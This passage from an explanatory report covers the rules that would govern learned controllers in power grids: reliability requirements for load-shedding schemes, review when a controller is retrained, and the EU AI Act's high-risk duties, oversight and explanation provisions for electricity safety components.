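| It sheds enough | The scheme must deal with the contingencies it was designed for |
| It does not shed needlessly | If a faulty component triggers the scheme by accident, the grid must stay stable and within limits |
| It tolerates bad measurements | The failure of one component must not stop the grid from meeting its performance requirements |
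| People can investigate it | The owner must analyse each operation, and each failure to operate, within 120 days |

Schemes with limited impact are exempt from the second and third requirements in the table. Before a scheme enters service, the regional reliability coordinator reviews it, and the owner must supply information about its control logic and settings. A change to the logic triggers a new review, which can take the coordinator up to four months. Retraining a neural network changes its logic, so a utility could hardly retrain a load-shedding agent twice a week, the schedule the Zhangjiagang team used for its voltage agent.

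The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Its recitals describe such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A load-shedding controller fits this description well, but a controller that regulates voltage all day fits less clearly because the grid depends on voltage regulation in normal operation. The main duties for this group of systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

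From that date, providers will need a risk-management process, technical documentation, automatic logs, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the Act, backup plans are one way to achieve robustness, and a fallback relay would count as one. People who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, avoid over-relying on it, and stop the system. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. For electricity supply, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body.

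None of these rules requires feature attribution. The AI Act comes closest because it refers to the interpretation tools available to the people in charge, but it does not specify which tool to use, so a decision tree or a simulated alternative could also serve. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that high-risk systems help to make about them. This right excludes critical infrastructure, so a household disconnected by a learned controller could not use it to demand the reason.
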